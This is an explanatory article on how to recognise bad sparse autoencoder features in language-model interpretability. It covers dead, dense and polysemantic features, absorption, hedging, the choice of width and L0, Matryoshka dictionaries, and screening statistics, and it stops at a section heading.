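# Bad features in sparse autoencoders: how to recognise them and when to stop interpreting them

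## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what makes one bad

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network into parts a person can read. Each part is a *feature*, a unit of the autoencoder with a rule for when it fires (takes a value above zero) and a direction that it adds to the output when it fires. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, usually apply the technique to language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation vector*. The autoencoder breaks this vector into features.

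*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) extended the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of the resulting features are easy to interpret, such as one that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that fires on Arabic script. Others fire on passages with nothing evident in common, or never fire.

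Researchers often have no labels to check a feature against, so they have to judge it by its own behaviour. This is the case when they use features to find concepts that nobody specified in advance, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider the strength of features. They argue that features are weak tools for acting on a concept someone has already named, and point to 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers built on features did no better than classifiers built directly on the activation vectors.

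### From neurons to features

Single neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. A space with many dimensions has room for a very large number of such directions (Bal, 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*). The overlaps do little harm when few concepts are present at once, but they leave each neuron partly representing many concepts.

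A sparse autoencoder responds by learning many more features than the activation vector has dimensions, while allowing only a few of them to fire on any one token. The full set of features is the *dictionary*, and their number is its *width*. The encoder computes a value for each feature, and the decoder adds the features back together:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

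Here x is the activation vector, x̂ its reconstruction and m the width. The encoder direction eᵢ and the number cᵢ determine when feature i fires and how strongly; ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder direction dᵢ is the vector that the feature contributes, and b is an offset common to all tokens. Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the value fᵢ measures how much of a feature is in use, and dᵢ specifies what the feature represents. The two come from separate sets of learned numbers, so they may not match, and several of the faults below result from such a mismatch.

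Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small. In the older form the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Templeton and colleagues multiply each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to compensate. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is only the reconstruction error.

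Two numbers summarise the result. *L0* is the average number of features active on one token; with TopK it is simply k. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation vector. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the autoencoder does no better than guessing the average every time. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, all with an L0 below 300 and an explained variance of at least 65%.

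Take the activation vector (3, 4), an offset of zero, and two features with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). With values of 3 and 4, the features reconstruct the vector exactly, and L0 is 2. Setting the first feature's value to zero changes the reconstruction to (0, 4). The squared error is then 9, out of the vector's squared length of 25, and the remaining feature accounts for the other 16, or 64%. A TopK encoder with k = 1 would give the same reconstruction, since it would keep only the larger value, 4. Under the older loss with λ = 1, the exact reconstruction has an error of 0 and a penalty of 7, for a total of 7. Values of 2.5 and 3.5 give an error of 0.5 and a penalty of 6, for a total of 6.5, so minimising the loss shrinks the values and makes the reconstruction less accurate. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason for abandoning the penalty.

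In a real dictionary the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and the error from silencing one feature depends on which others are active. The arithmetic also doesn't measure whether a feature means anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well while missing most of the directions they were built from. Four kinds of autoencoder were trained on artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as concepts do in real text, all four kinds reached an explained variance of about 71%. Three of them had found only 7–9% of the known directions, nearly all of them common ones. TopK did best, at 43%. We can therefore infer little about any particular feature from a good explained variance, which measures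 only reconstruction.

### What a researcher sees

Bricken and colleagues published a page of evidence for each feature they learned, and Neuronpedia, a public website for searching about 50 million features and similar vectors, uses the same layout. The centre of each page is a list of *activating examples*, passages of text on which the feature fires, usually with the strongest first. Nearby are a histogram of the feature's values when it is active and its *firing frequency*, the fraction of tokens on which it is active.

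The histogram guards against the common mistake of judging a feature only by its top examples, which can make it look cleaner than it is. Bricken and colleagues found that 81% of the tokens that activated their Arabic-script feature were in Arabic script, compared with 0.13% of the training text. The share was 25% where the feature barely fired and 98% where its value exceeded 5. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. They suggest several possible causes, including that a weak value reflects the model's low confidence or that the autoencoder has failed to separate neighbouring concepts.

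The page also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, calculate these by multiplying the decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses at its last step to turn an activation vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This skips all the layers in between, so it is a rough guide for a feature early in the model. The last item is the *description*, a short phrase that a language model writes after seeing the top examples. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, some descriptions have a score of up to 100, which comes from a second round of questions to a language model, and users can enter their own text to see whether the feature fires.

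Neuronpedia describes one feature in layer 29 of Google's model Gemma 3 as "LLM / LLMs", and gives no score for the description. The description is probably too narrow. The feature fires on 0.572% of tokens, or about one in 175, which is a lot for a single abbreviation, even in the chat logs the page draws on. The tokens it promotes, such as "Rs", "Ms", "Cs" and "Bs", are endings of plural abbreviations in general. A few minutes with the page's test box would settle the question.

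Another page on Neuronpedia has no description, no examples and a firing frequency of 0.000%. It still lists promoted tokens ("stanov", "uzzi", "umber") because that list depends only on the decoder direction, which every feature has. The page uses a sample of about 3 million tokens, but Templeton and colleagues call a feature dead only if it doesn't fire on 10 million tokens. A feature with a blank page may therefore be rare rather than dead.

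### The ways a feature can be bad

Peng and colleagues define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and a concept as a quality of the input that someone can describe in words. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) similarly treats the quality of a whole autoencoder as the degree to which its directions align with meaningful properties. Researchers can't observe that alignment directly in a real model, so they use separate tests that each catch a different kind of failure.

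The most basic way a feature can be bad is by firing too rarely or too often. A *dead* feature never or almost never fires, and a large dictionary may consist mostly of dead features. In the three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, the dead share rose from 2% to 35% to 65% as the width grew. A *dense* feature fires on a large share of all tokens, and few concepts we can name occur that often. Dense features are hard to set aside because they supply a disproportionate share of the activity. Zhang and Wang measured hundreds of autoencoders and found that, in dictionaries of 4,000 features and more, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activity on an input. They also found that the features contributing most were systematically less interpretable.

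Other features fire at a reasonable rate but on text with no common theme. If neither people nor models can find a pattern in the activating examples, the feature is *noisy*. If the examples fall into two or more unrelated groups, it is *polysemantic*, like the neuron that Bricken and colleagues found. Zhang and Wang give the hypothetical example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) describes such mixtures as routine even in autoencoders with the best possible sparsity and reconstruction, so they are not a sign that training went wrong. Whether a feature is classed as noisy or polysemantic depends partly on how long the reader studies its examples. Bricken and colleagues report that some features made no sense to them at first but did after a closer look.

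A feature may also have clean activating examples and still miss most cases of the concept they suggest. The examples cannot reveal this, since they show only where the feature fired. *Sensitivity* measures how often the feature fires on new text of the same kind. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked at 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 and found 82 that fired on half or fewer of the new passages. Sometimes the gap is harmless. For example, the Arabic-script feature does not fire on the prefix "al-", but another Arabic-script feature does. In other cases, a more specific feature fires in place of a general one on some of the text the general one should cover, which researchers call absorption.

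A feature may also belong to one training run rather than to the model. *Seed stability* is how often a matching feature appears when someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random start. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data from different starts learn substantially different features. Individual features can be much more stable, though. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from scratch, trained an autoencoder on it, and found an Arabic-script feature whose activity correlated with the original feature's at 0.91.

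Finally, changing the feature may do nothing to the model. In a small artificial model with known concepts, Bal looked for features whose decoder directions matched a concept almost perfectly. 2 of 22 such features in a well-trained autoencoder, and 17 of 22 in a degraded one, never fired when their concept was present, so silencing them had no effect. Some could still change the model's output when Bal forced them on. Researchers should therefore try both silencing and amplifying a feature before concluding that it does nothing.

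The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, also lists duplication as a failure mode. A duplicate can pass every test that examines one feature at a time, because the fault is that two features represent the same concept.

Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a feature will pass the next, as two examples from Arad and colleagues show. They gave each feature an input score, the share of its strongest activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes, and an output score, which measures how much more likely those promoted tokens become when someone amplifies the feature. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" in its various spellings and has an input score of 0.82. Judged by its examples, it is excellent, but its output score is 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately leaves no trace of the concept in the text,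 and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat the word "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0, because none of its strongest activating tokens are among the hair words it promotes, but its output score is 0.81. Amplifying it produces a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Whether either feature is bad depends on its use. The first could be used to detect a word and the second to steer the model's output. Arad and colleagues found that early layers mostly hold features of the first kind and late layers features of the second, so a low output score in an early layer is close to normal. This is a reason to keep the results of different tests separate. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for features, averages each feature's scores for activation, selectivity and causal effect. A feature with perfect scores for activation and selectivity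 but zero for causal effect would get 67 out of 100, the same as a feature that scored 67 on all three.

A feature's page can also look wrong when nothing went wrong in training. A bad description is a false or loose account of a feature that may itself be clean. An example is the label "stop" for a feature that fires only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues note that such a label can still score highly. A diffuse concept is one that the model spreads over several directions or a continuous region, so that no single feature represents it. Anthropic's interpretability publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, discussed this possibility after Engels and colleagues described multidimensional features.

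## Why training for reconstruction produces bad features

A sparse autoencoder's training loss combines reconstruction error with a limit on feature activity, and neither part measures whether a person could understand the features. Researchers hope that sparsity will make them understandable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) calls sparsity a proxy for interpretability and points out that optimising hard for sparsity produces characteristic faults.

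Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a dictionary has infinitely many features, their decoder directions cover every direction in activation space, and only one feature fires on each token. Every activation vector then has a feature pointing exactly along it, so the reconstruction is perfect and L0 is 1. No dictionary could do better on either part of the loss, yet this one reveals no structure in the model, since it would work equally well for any other model.

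In two dimensions, a few features are enough to get close to this limit. With 8 evenly spaced directions, no vector is more than 22.5 degrees from the nearest one, and a single feature captures at least 85% of the vector's squared length. With 100 directions, it captures at least 99.9%. Activation vectors in language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Covering such a space would take an impossible number of features, so real dictionaries stay far from the limit. But they are trained with the same loss, and training can lower it in ways that make features harder to interpret. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, for example, dictionaries reconstructed their inputs well but missed most of the true directions.

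### Absorption

Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular unit vectors, a and d. Every dog is an animal, so the activation vector for a dog is a + d, while the vector for any other animal is just a. A readable dictionary would have one feature for each of a and d. On a dog, both features would fire with a value of 1, giving an L0 of 2 and a total activation of 2.

The sparsity penalty can be lower if the dog feature's decoder direction is (a + d)/√2, which also has length 1. On a dog, this feature can then fire alone with a value of √2, about 1.41, and reconstruct a + d exactly. L0 falls to 1 and total activation to 1.41. The animal feature must no longer fire on dogs, or the reconstruction would contain too much of a. With an encoder direction of a − d, it fires on cats and horses but not on dogs, because the direction's product with a is 1 and its product with a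 + d is 0. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty favours one over the other, and it is lower for the dictionary whose animal feature doesn't fire on dogs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this fault and proved that it lowers the loss. They let the degree of absorption, δ, run from 0 to 1, with a − δd as the animal feature's encoder direction and d + δa as the dog feature's decoder direction. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average total activation is

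p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability of a dog and p₁₀ the probability of another animal. Their decoder direction gets longer as δ grows, so total activation on a dog falls to 1 rather than 1.41. If 5% of tokens are dogs and 20% are other animals, full absorption lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.25. Each increase in δ lowers it further, so training pushes towards full absorption. The proof assumes that the encoder and decoder take this form, but ordinary training arrived at the same solution in an artificial model with four known concepts.

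Replacing the penalty with a TopK rule doesn't help. Using one feature instead of two frees a place among the k active features, which another feature can use to reduce the error. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in an artificial model with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK in which the number of active features can vary between tokens but averages k over a batch.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general concept varied between inputs, the general feature still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it did not fire when the general concept was weaker than usual. When the specific concept sometimes occurred without the general one, the general feature fired at 0.67 when both were present. Weak firing on obvious examples of a concept may indicate absorption.

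Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by testing spelling, where the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts that list words with their first letters and end with a word whose letter is missing. For each of the 26 letters, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in activation vectors. They then searched the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2, for the feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe. No dictionary's features identified first letters as well as the probes did.

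One feature in layer 3 appears to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it catches, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short". A different feature, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, fires instead. That feature's decoder direction is only about a fifth as aligned with the S probe as the main feature's, but its value on "short" is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

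Silencing the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the letter S far more than silencing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the S direction from the feature's contribution. This is good evidence that the model represents "short" as starting with S and uses the S information in the "short" feature, and that the main feature fails to activate because of a fault in the dictionary.

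Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The counts are probably too low, because a case qualified only if all the main features for the letter were completely inactive and one other feature had a much larger effect than the rest. This excludes partial absorption and absorption by several features at once. The method also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later token. A low measured rate in those later layers is therefore little evidence that absorption is rare there.

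Absorption also affects features for meaning, where the hierarchy is less strict than in spelling. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of increasing width on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the 300-feature dictionary, one feature fired on female words in general, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-feature dictionary, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a bound that predicts where absorption will appear, and the bound held in synthetic data with deep hierarchies and with correlated concepts at the same level.

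### Splitting and composite features

In *feature splitting*, a wider dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. A feature for punctuation marks might split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Each is easy to interpret, but the dictionary no longer has a feature for punctuation, even though the model may use that concept. The punctuation direction remains as a component of each specific feature's decoder direction.

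Chanin and colleagues found a split of this kind in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". They detected splits by training a classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. They took an increase of more than 0.03 in the F1 score as a sign that the added feature represented a meaningful part of the concept. Adding the second feature produced such an increase for L, but extra features barely helped for N.

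Splitting does less harm than absorption because the pieces are easy to find and study together. A reader who finds the lowercase "l" feature can guess that a capital "L" feature exists, but a reader who finds the "starts with S" feature has no reason to guess that "short" is missing from it. Splitting also makes width a poor guide to how much a dictionary covers. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Patrick Leask and others that when a dictionary doubled in width, only about a third of the larger dictionary's features represented new concepts. The rest covered concepts from the smaller dictionary more sparsely.

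Training also favours *composite* features, which combine concepts that are independent in the model, for the same reason. If "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular directions of length 1, separate features reconstruct a red triangle with an L0 of 2 and a total activation of 2. A single "red triangle" feature reconstructs it with an L0 of 1 and an activation of 1.41, as in the dog example. Covering every combination takes more features, since ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate features but 100 composite ones, so a wide dictionary has more room for composites. A composite feature can be clear to a reader and still misrepresent how the model organises the information.

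### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes a different fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when a dictionary has too few features for all the concepts, it mixes correlated concepts into the features it has. This mixing, called *hedging*, comes from the reconstruction error rather than from sparsity.

One of their examples is small enough to work through. Return to animals and dogs, and suppose that the dictionary has a single feature, with the same direction for encoder and decoder. Other animals make up 30% of inputs and dogs 10%. If the feature points exactly along a, it reconstructs other animals perfectly and leaves an error of 1 on each dog, for an average of 0.100. If it tilts by an angle θ towards d, the average error becomes

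0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The squared error is smallest, at 0.070, when the feature is tilted by about 17 degrees. The tilted feature reconstructs every animal slightly inaccurately, but its error on dogs is smaller than the untilted feature's, which lowers the overall squared error. Both features fire on the same inputs, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the tilt.

Hedging can also occur between concepts that don't form a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues studied artificial models with two concepts and a single feature to represent them. When the concepts tended to occur together, the feature for one included some of the other's direction, although a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented this. When the concepts tended to exclude each other, the feature included a negative amount of the other's direction, and no sparsity penalty helped. Both problems disappeared when there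 was one feature available for each concept.

Hedging affects both the encoder and decoder directions, whereas absorption puts a negative component in the general feature's encoder direction and leaves its decoder direction intact. One experiment used this difference to measure hedging in language models. It added 64 features to a trained dictionary, continued training both the original and the enlarged version, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Movement along the new directions suggests that the old features had included part of the concepts the new features learned.

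Dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with 4,096 features or fewer showed by far the most hedging, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one case, a single feature added to a dictionary came to fire on stylesheet code in web pages. The existing feature that lost the largest component along the new feature's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link to stylesheets. Hedging probably affects most features to some degree, since every dictionary so far seems to be too narrow for all the concepts in its model. How much it matters in dictionaries with millions of features is unknown.

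### The wrong number of active features

Too low an L0 produces a similar mixture even when the dictionary is wide enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built an artificial model with five concepts, with an average of two present at a time, and made one concept correlate with the other four. A dictionary with five features and an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts. A second dictionary, started at the correct solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from that solution, and its features for the four concepts each picked up some of the fifth concept's direction.

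This kind of mixing could be common in language, where most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. For example, the researchers suggest that a feature for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". This component would look like noise to someone reading the feature's examples.

A larger artificial model had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. Dictionaries trained with an L0 of 11 recovered every concept. With an L0 of 18, some features mixed concepts, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every feature was affected.

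The researchers also tested whether a dictionary with wrong directions can reconstruct better than the correct one. They built the correct dictionary by hand from the known directions, limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the trained dictionary on 100,000 artificial vectors. The correct dictionary had an average squared error of 4.88, while the trained one had an error of 2.73. With 11 concepts present and only five features allowed, the correct dictionary must leave out about six concepts, while mixed directions recover a little of each. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained dictionary explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one.

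This undermines the standard practice of plotting explained variance against L0 and preferring whichever autoencoder design is higher. Below the true L0, a perfect dictionary would score lower than an incorrect one and be rejected. Training with too low an L0 also does damage that is hard to undo. Many features stayed wrong even after L0 was raised to the right value during training, whereas starting too high and lowering L0 to the right value recovered the concepts.

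Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it indirectly. They took the dot product of each activation vector with every decoder direction. If each feature represents one concept and most concepts are absent from most tokens, most of these products should be close to zero. Directions that mix concepts should make them larger. They ranked the products and used one from near the middle as their measure. In the artificial model, this measure was lowest when the autoencoder's L0 matched the true L0 of 11.

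In dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on small sets of features also worked best near that value. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers estimated that the right L0 was 200–250. Most of the public dictionaries they looked up had an L0 below 100.

Their case that these dictionaries are too sparse is plausible, but weaker than the artificial result. In one Gemma layer, the measure barely changed above an L0 of 200, so it detects an L0 that is too low better than one that is too high. The first-letter study by Chanin and colleagues also points to lower L0 values in the same model. Its cleanest letter features came from dictionaries with an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, though the best value differed between letters.

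The right L0 may vary from feature to feature. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some features were cleaner than at 200, while others were more mixed. A feature may therefore be bad because L0 is wrong for it, even if the dictionary's average L0 is reasonable.

### What more width and more active features buy and cost

Widening a dictionary and allowing more active features both improve reconstruction. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries. With 32 active features (k = 32), the formula gives an explained variance of about 64% for a million features and 70% for 16 million. Raising k to 128 with a million features gives about 72%, so four times as many active features help slightly more than 16 times the width. The formula also includes an error of about 20% at k = 32 that no amount of width removes. The researchers suggest that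 unstructured noise in the activation vectors may account for some of this error.

Greater width also reduces hedging and lets a dictionary include rarer concepts. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally contained better single features for 61 known classification tasks. But greater width also increases absorption, splitting and the number of composite features, and it lowers sensitivity. Bussmann and colleagues report that larger dictionaries of the standard designs often do worse on practical tests.

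These results conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues chose the best feature for each task from the whole dictionary, so a wider dictionary gave them more candidates. They also read each feature's value before the TopK step, so a feature outside the top k could still score well. Absorption tests, by contrast, count every case where the expected features fail to fire.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found another possible drawback of wider dictionaries in Qwen3 1.7B. They ran the model on reconstructed activations and measured how much of its performance remained. For the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, the results varied more from layer to layer with dictionaries of 65,000 features than with dictionaries of 16,000 at the same L0. They suggest that splitting and absorption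 are the reason, but did not test this.

Raising L0, the number of features active on each token, generally helps a feature catch more cases of its concept but also causes more false alarms. In the first-letter study, features from dictionaries with a low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many words, and a high L0 had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made a feature's firing harder to predict from simple word patterns. It also improved the match between features and known concepts at first, but at an L0 of 512 in GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers, the match got worse and many features became dense.

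Before interpreting a suspicious feature, a researcher should therefore check the dictionary's width and L0. A blurred feature in a narrow dictionary is likely to mix correlated concepts, and even a clean feature is likely to miss some instances of its concept if the dictionary is wide and very sparse.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka autoencoders, which change the loss to discourage absorption. They order the features and divide them into nested groups, for example the first 2,048, the first 6,144 and so on up to the full dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the activation vector using only its own features, and the loss adds up the errors of all the groups.

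This helps, for example, when the animal feature is in the smallest group and the dog feature is outside it. If the animal feature fires on a dog, the smallest group reconstructs a and has a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. Absorption still reduces the number of active features in the full dictionary by one, but it now increases the smallest group's error.

Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features in five nested groups. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed an average of one feature per letter, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary dictionary, and took about 50% longer to train. A language model judged both dictionaries' features about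 equally interpretable, which suggests that descriptions and their scores would not have revealed the difference in absorption.

Matryoshka training loses only two percentage points of explained variance, but it also causes hedging. The small groups are in effect narrow dictionaries, and Chanin and colleagues showed that they mix correlated concepts as narrow dictionaries do. Hedging adds some of the dog direction to the animal feature's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so the researchers tried to make the two cancel by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In an artificial model with one general and three specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, making each group's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger group improved several benchmark scores over both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka designs. However, no single set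 of weights can balance hedging and absorption for every feature. Martin-Linares and Ling add that Matryoshka features can still be redundant or composite, and can differ between training runs.

Other designs show that better reconstruction doesn't always mean better features. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several on GPT-2 small. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose features one at a time to fit whatever error remains, had the best reconstruction but the least interpretable features. They also did worse than plain TopK on absorption and splitting. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) suggests a possible reason. On synthetic data, Matching Pursuit autoencoders explained more variance as the concept directions overlapped more, which implies that they were fitting the noise from the overlaps.

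Reconstruction can improve without making the features worse, though. Cao and colleagues propose an autoencoder that assigns specific features to general ones, such as a dog feature to an animal feature, and lets each specific feature fire only if its general feature fires. This design reconstructed better than both TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, and roughly matched Matryoshka on absorption. Its main drawback was a large number of dead features.

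### Why readability alone is not a target either

Reconstruction still matters. A dictionary with 26 perfect first-letter features would be easy to read but would leave out almost everything the model computes. A bad dictionary can also score well on measures of readability. Gao and colleagues scored features by how well simple word patterns predicted their firing, and a dictionary with 2,048 features and an L0 of 512 scored well. Many of its features fired on a very large share of tokens, so a rule that predicted firing almost everywhere was usually right.

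Even large dictionaries leave out a lot. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature dictionary, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A more common measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from replacing the activation vector with zeros. On this measure, the same dictionary preserves 98.2% of the performance, but zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score highly.

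Explained variance is an unreliable guide to these losses. He et al. found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance of their Qwen3 dictionaries but generally preserved more of the model's performance. Bussmann et al. found that Matryoshka dictionaries explained less variance than ordinary ones but, at higher L0, preserved the model's performance about as well. Running the model on the reconstruction is therefore the better test of what a dictionary leaves out. If the model loses much of its performance, failing to find a good feature for a concept is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because it may lie in the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

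## Screening by firing frequency and dictionary geometry

A large dictionary has too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers start with statistics that a program can compute for every feature. Two of the five statistics below need only the autoencoder's learned parameters, and the other three need one pass over a sample of activation vectors. Two of the five use the *cosine similarity* of two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

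| Statistic | How to compute it | What an extreme value suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | Share of sampled tokens on which fᵢ is above zero | Near zero: a dead or dying feature. Above 10%: a dense feature | The concept is rare in the sample, or matters on most tokens |
| Typical activation size | Average of fᵢ over the tokens where the feature fires, times the length of dᵢ | Very small: the feature picks up overlap from other concepts | The model gives the concept a short vector, or absorption has weakened the feature |
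| Similarity to nearest neighbour | Largest cosine similarity between dᵢ and any other decoder direction | Near 1: a duplicate, or one piece of a split concept | Two distinct concepts have similar effects |
| Encoder–decoder similarity | Cosine similarity between eᵢ and dᵢ | Near 0: the feature detects one thing and writes another | The encoder tilts away from neighbouring features to avoid confusing them |
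| Error added by silencing | Average of fᵢ²‖dᵢ‖² + 2fᵢ(r · dᵢ), where r = x − x̂ | Near zero or negative: the feature contributes nothing | The feature fires rarely, so its average is small |

The formula for the added error holds because silencing feature i removes fᵢdᵢ from x̂, which changes the error vector from r to r + fᵢdᵢ. When r is zero, as in the earlier example with the vector (3, 4), only the first term remains. If fᵢ is 3, dᵢ has length 1 and r · dᵢ is −2, the reconstruction already overshoots in that direction, and silencing the feature lowers the squared error by 3. Averaging over all tokens makes rare features look useless. Silencing a feature that fires with a value of 10 on one token in a million adds an error of 100 on that token but only 0.0001 on average, so the average over firing tokens is worth recording as well.

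A feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour is informative only if it is well above what random directions would produce. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, note that random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.035. The nearest neighbour is the most similar of thousands of features, so in a random dictionary of 16,384 features its similarity would be higher, about 0.17. Martin-Linares and Ling take high similarity between decoder directions as a sign of redundant or composite features, but it can also be harmless. Bricken and colleagues found three features with similar decoder directions for different kinds of base64, a way of writing data as text. Their encoder directions were further apart, which helped each feature avoid firing on the others' strings. How closely neighbours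 crowd a feature also helps predict whether it will reappear after retraining.

Because of this tilting, encoder–decoder similarity is usually well below 1 even in healthy features. In a replication of Bricken and colleagues' work, Neel Nanda found a median of 0.5 among features that fired at normal rates. Jedryszek and Crook use a much lower cutoff and call a feature alive if its similarity exceeds 0.1. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with and without an extra penalty on the size of the encoder and decoder weights. All the features passed the cutoff without the penalty, but only 1,699 passed with it, because the penalty had shrunk most of the others to zero. The similarities formed two well-separated groups, so the exact cutoff hardly mattered. With BatchTopK there was no such gap, so a cutoff of 0.1 would be arbitrary.

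Passing the filter is weak evidence that a feature is good. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 surviving features from the penalised dictionary, and a language model produced a valid description for only 185 of them, compared with all 300 features sampled from the other dictionary. The filter can also miss dead features. Many autoencoders start with matching encoder and decoder directions, and a feature that never fires gets no updates from the reconstruction loss, so the similarity between its two directions can stay near 1.

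### Dead features and how training revives them

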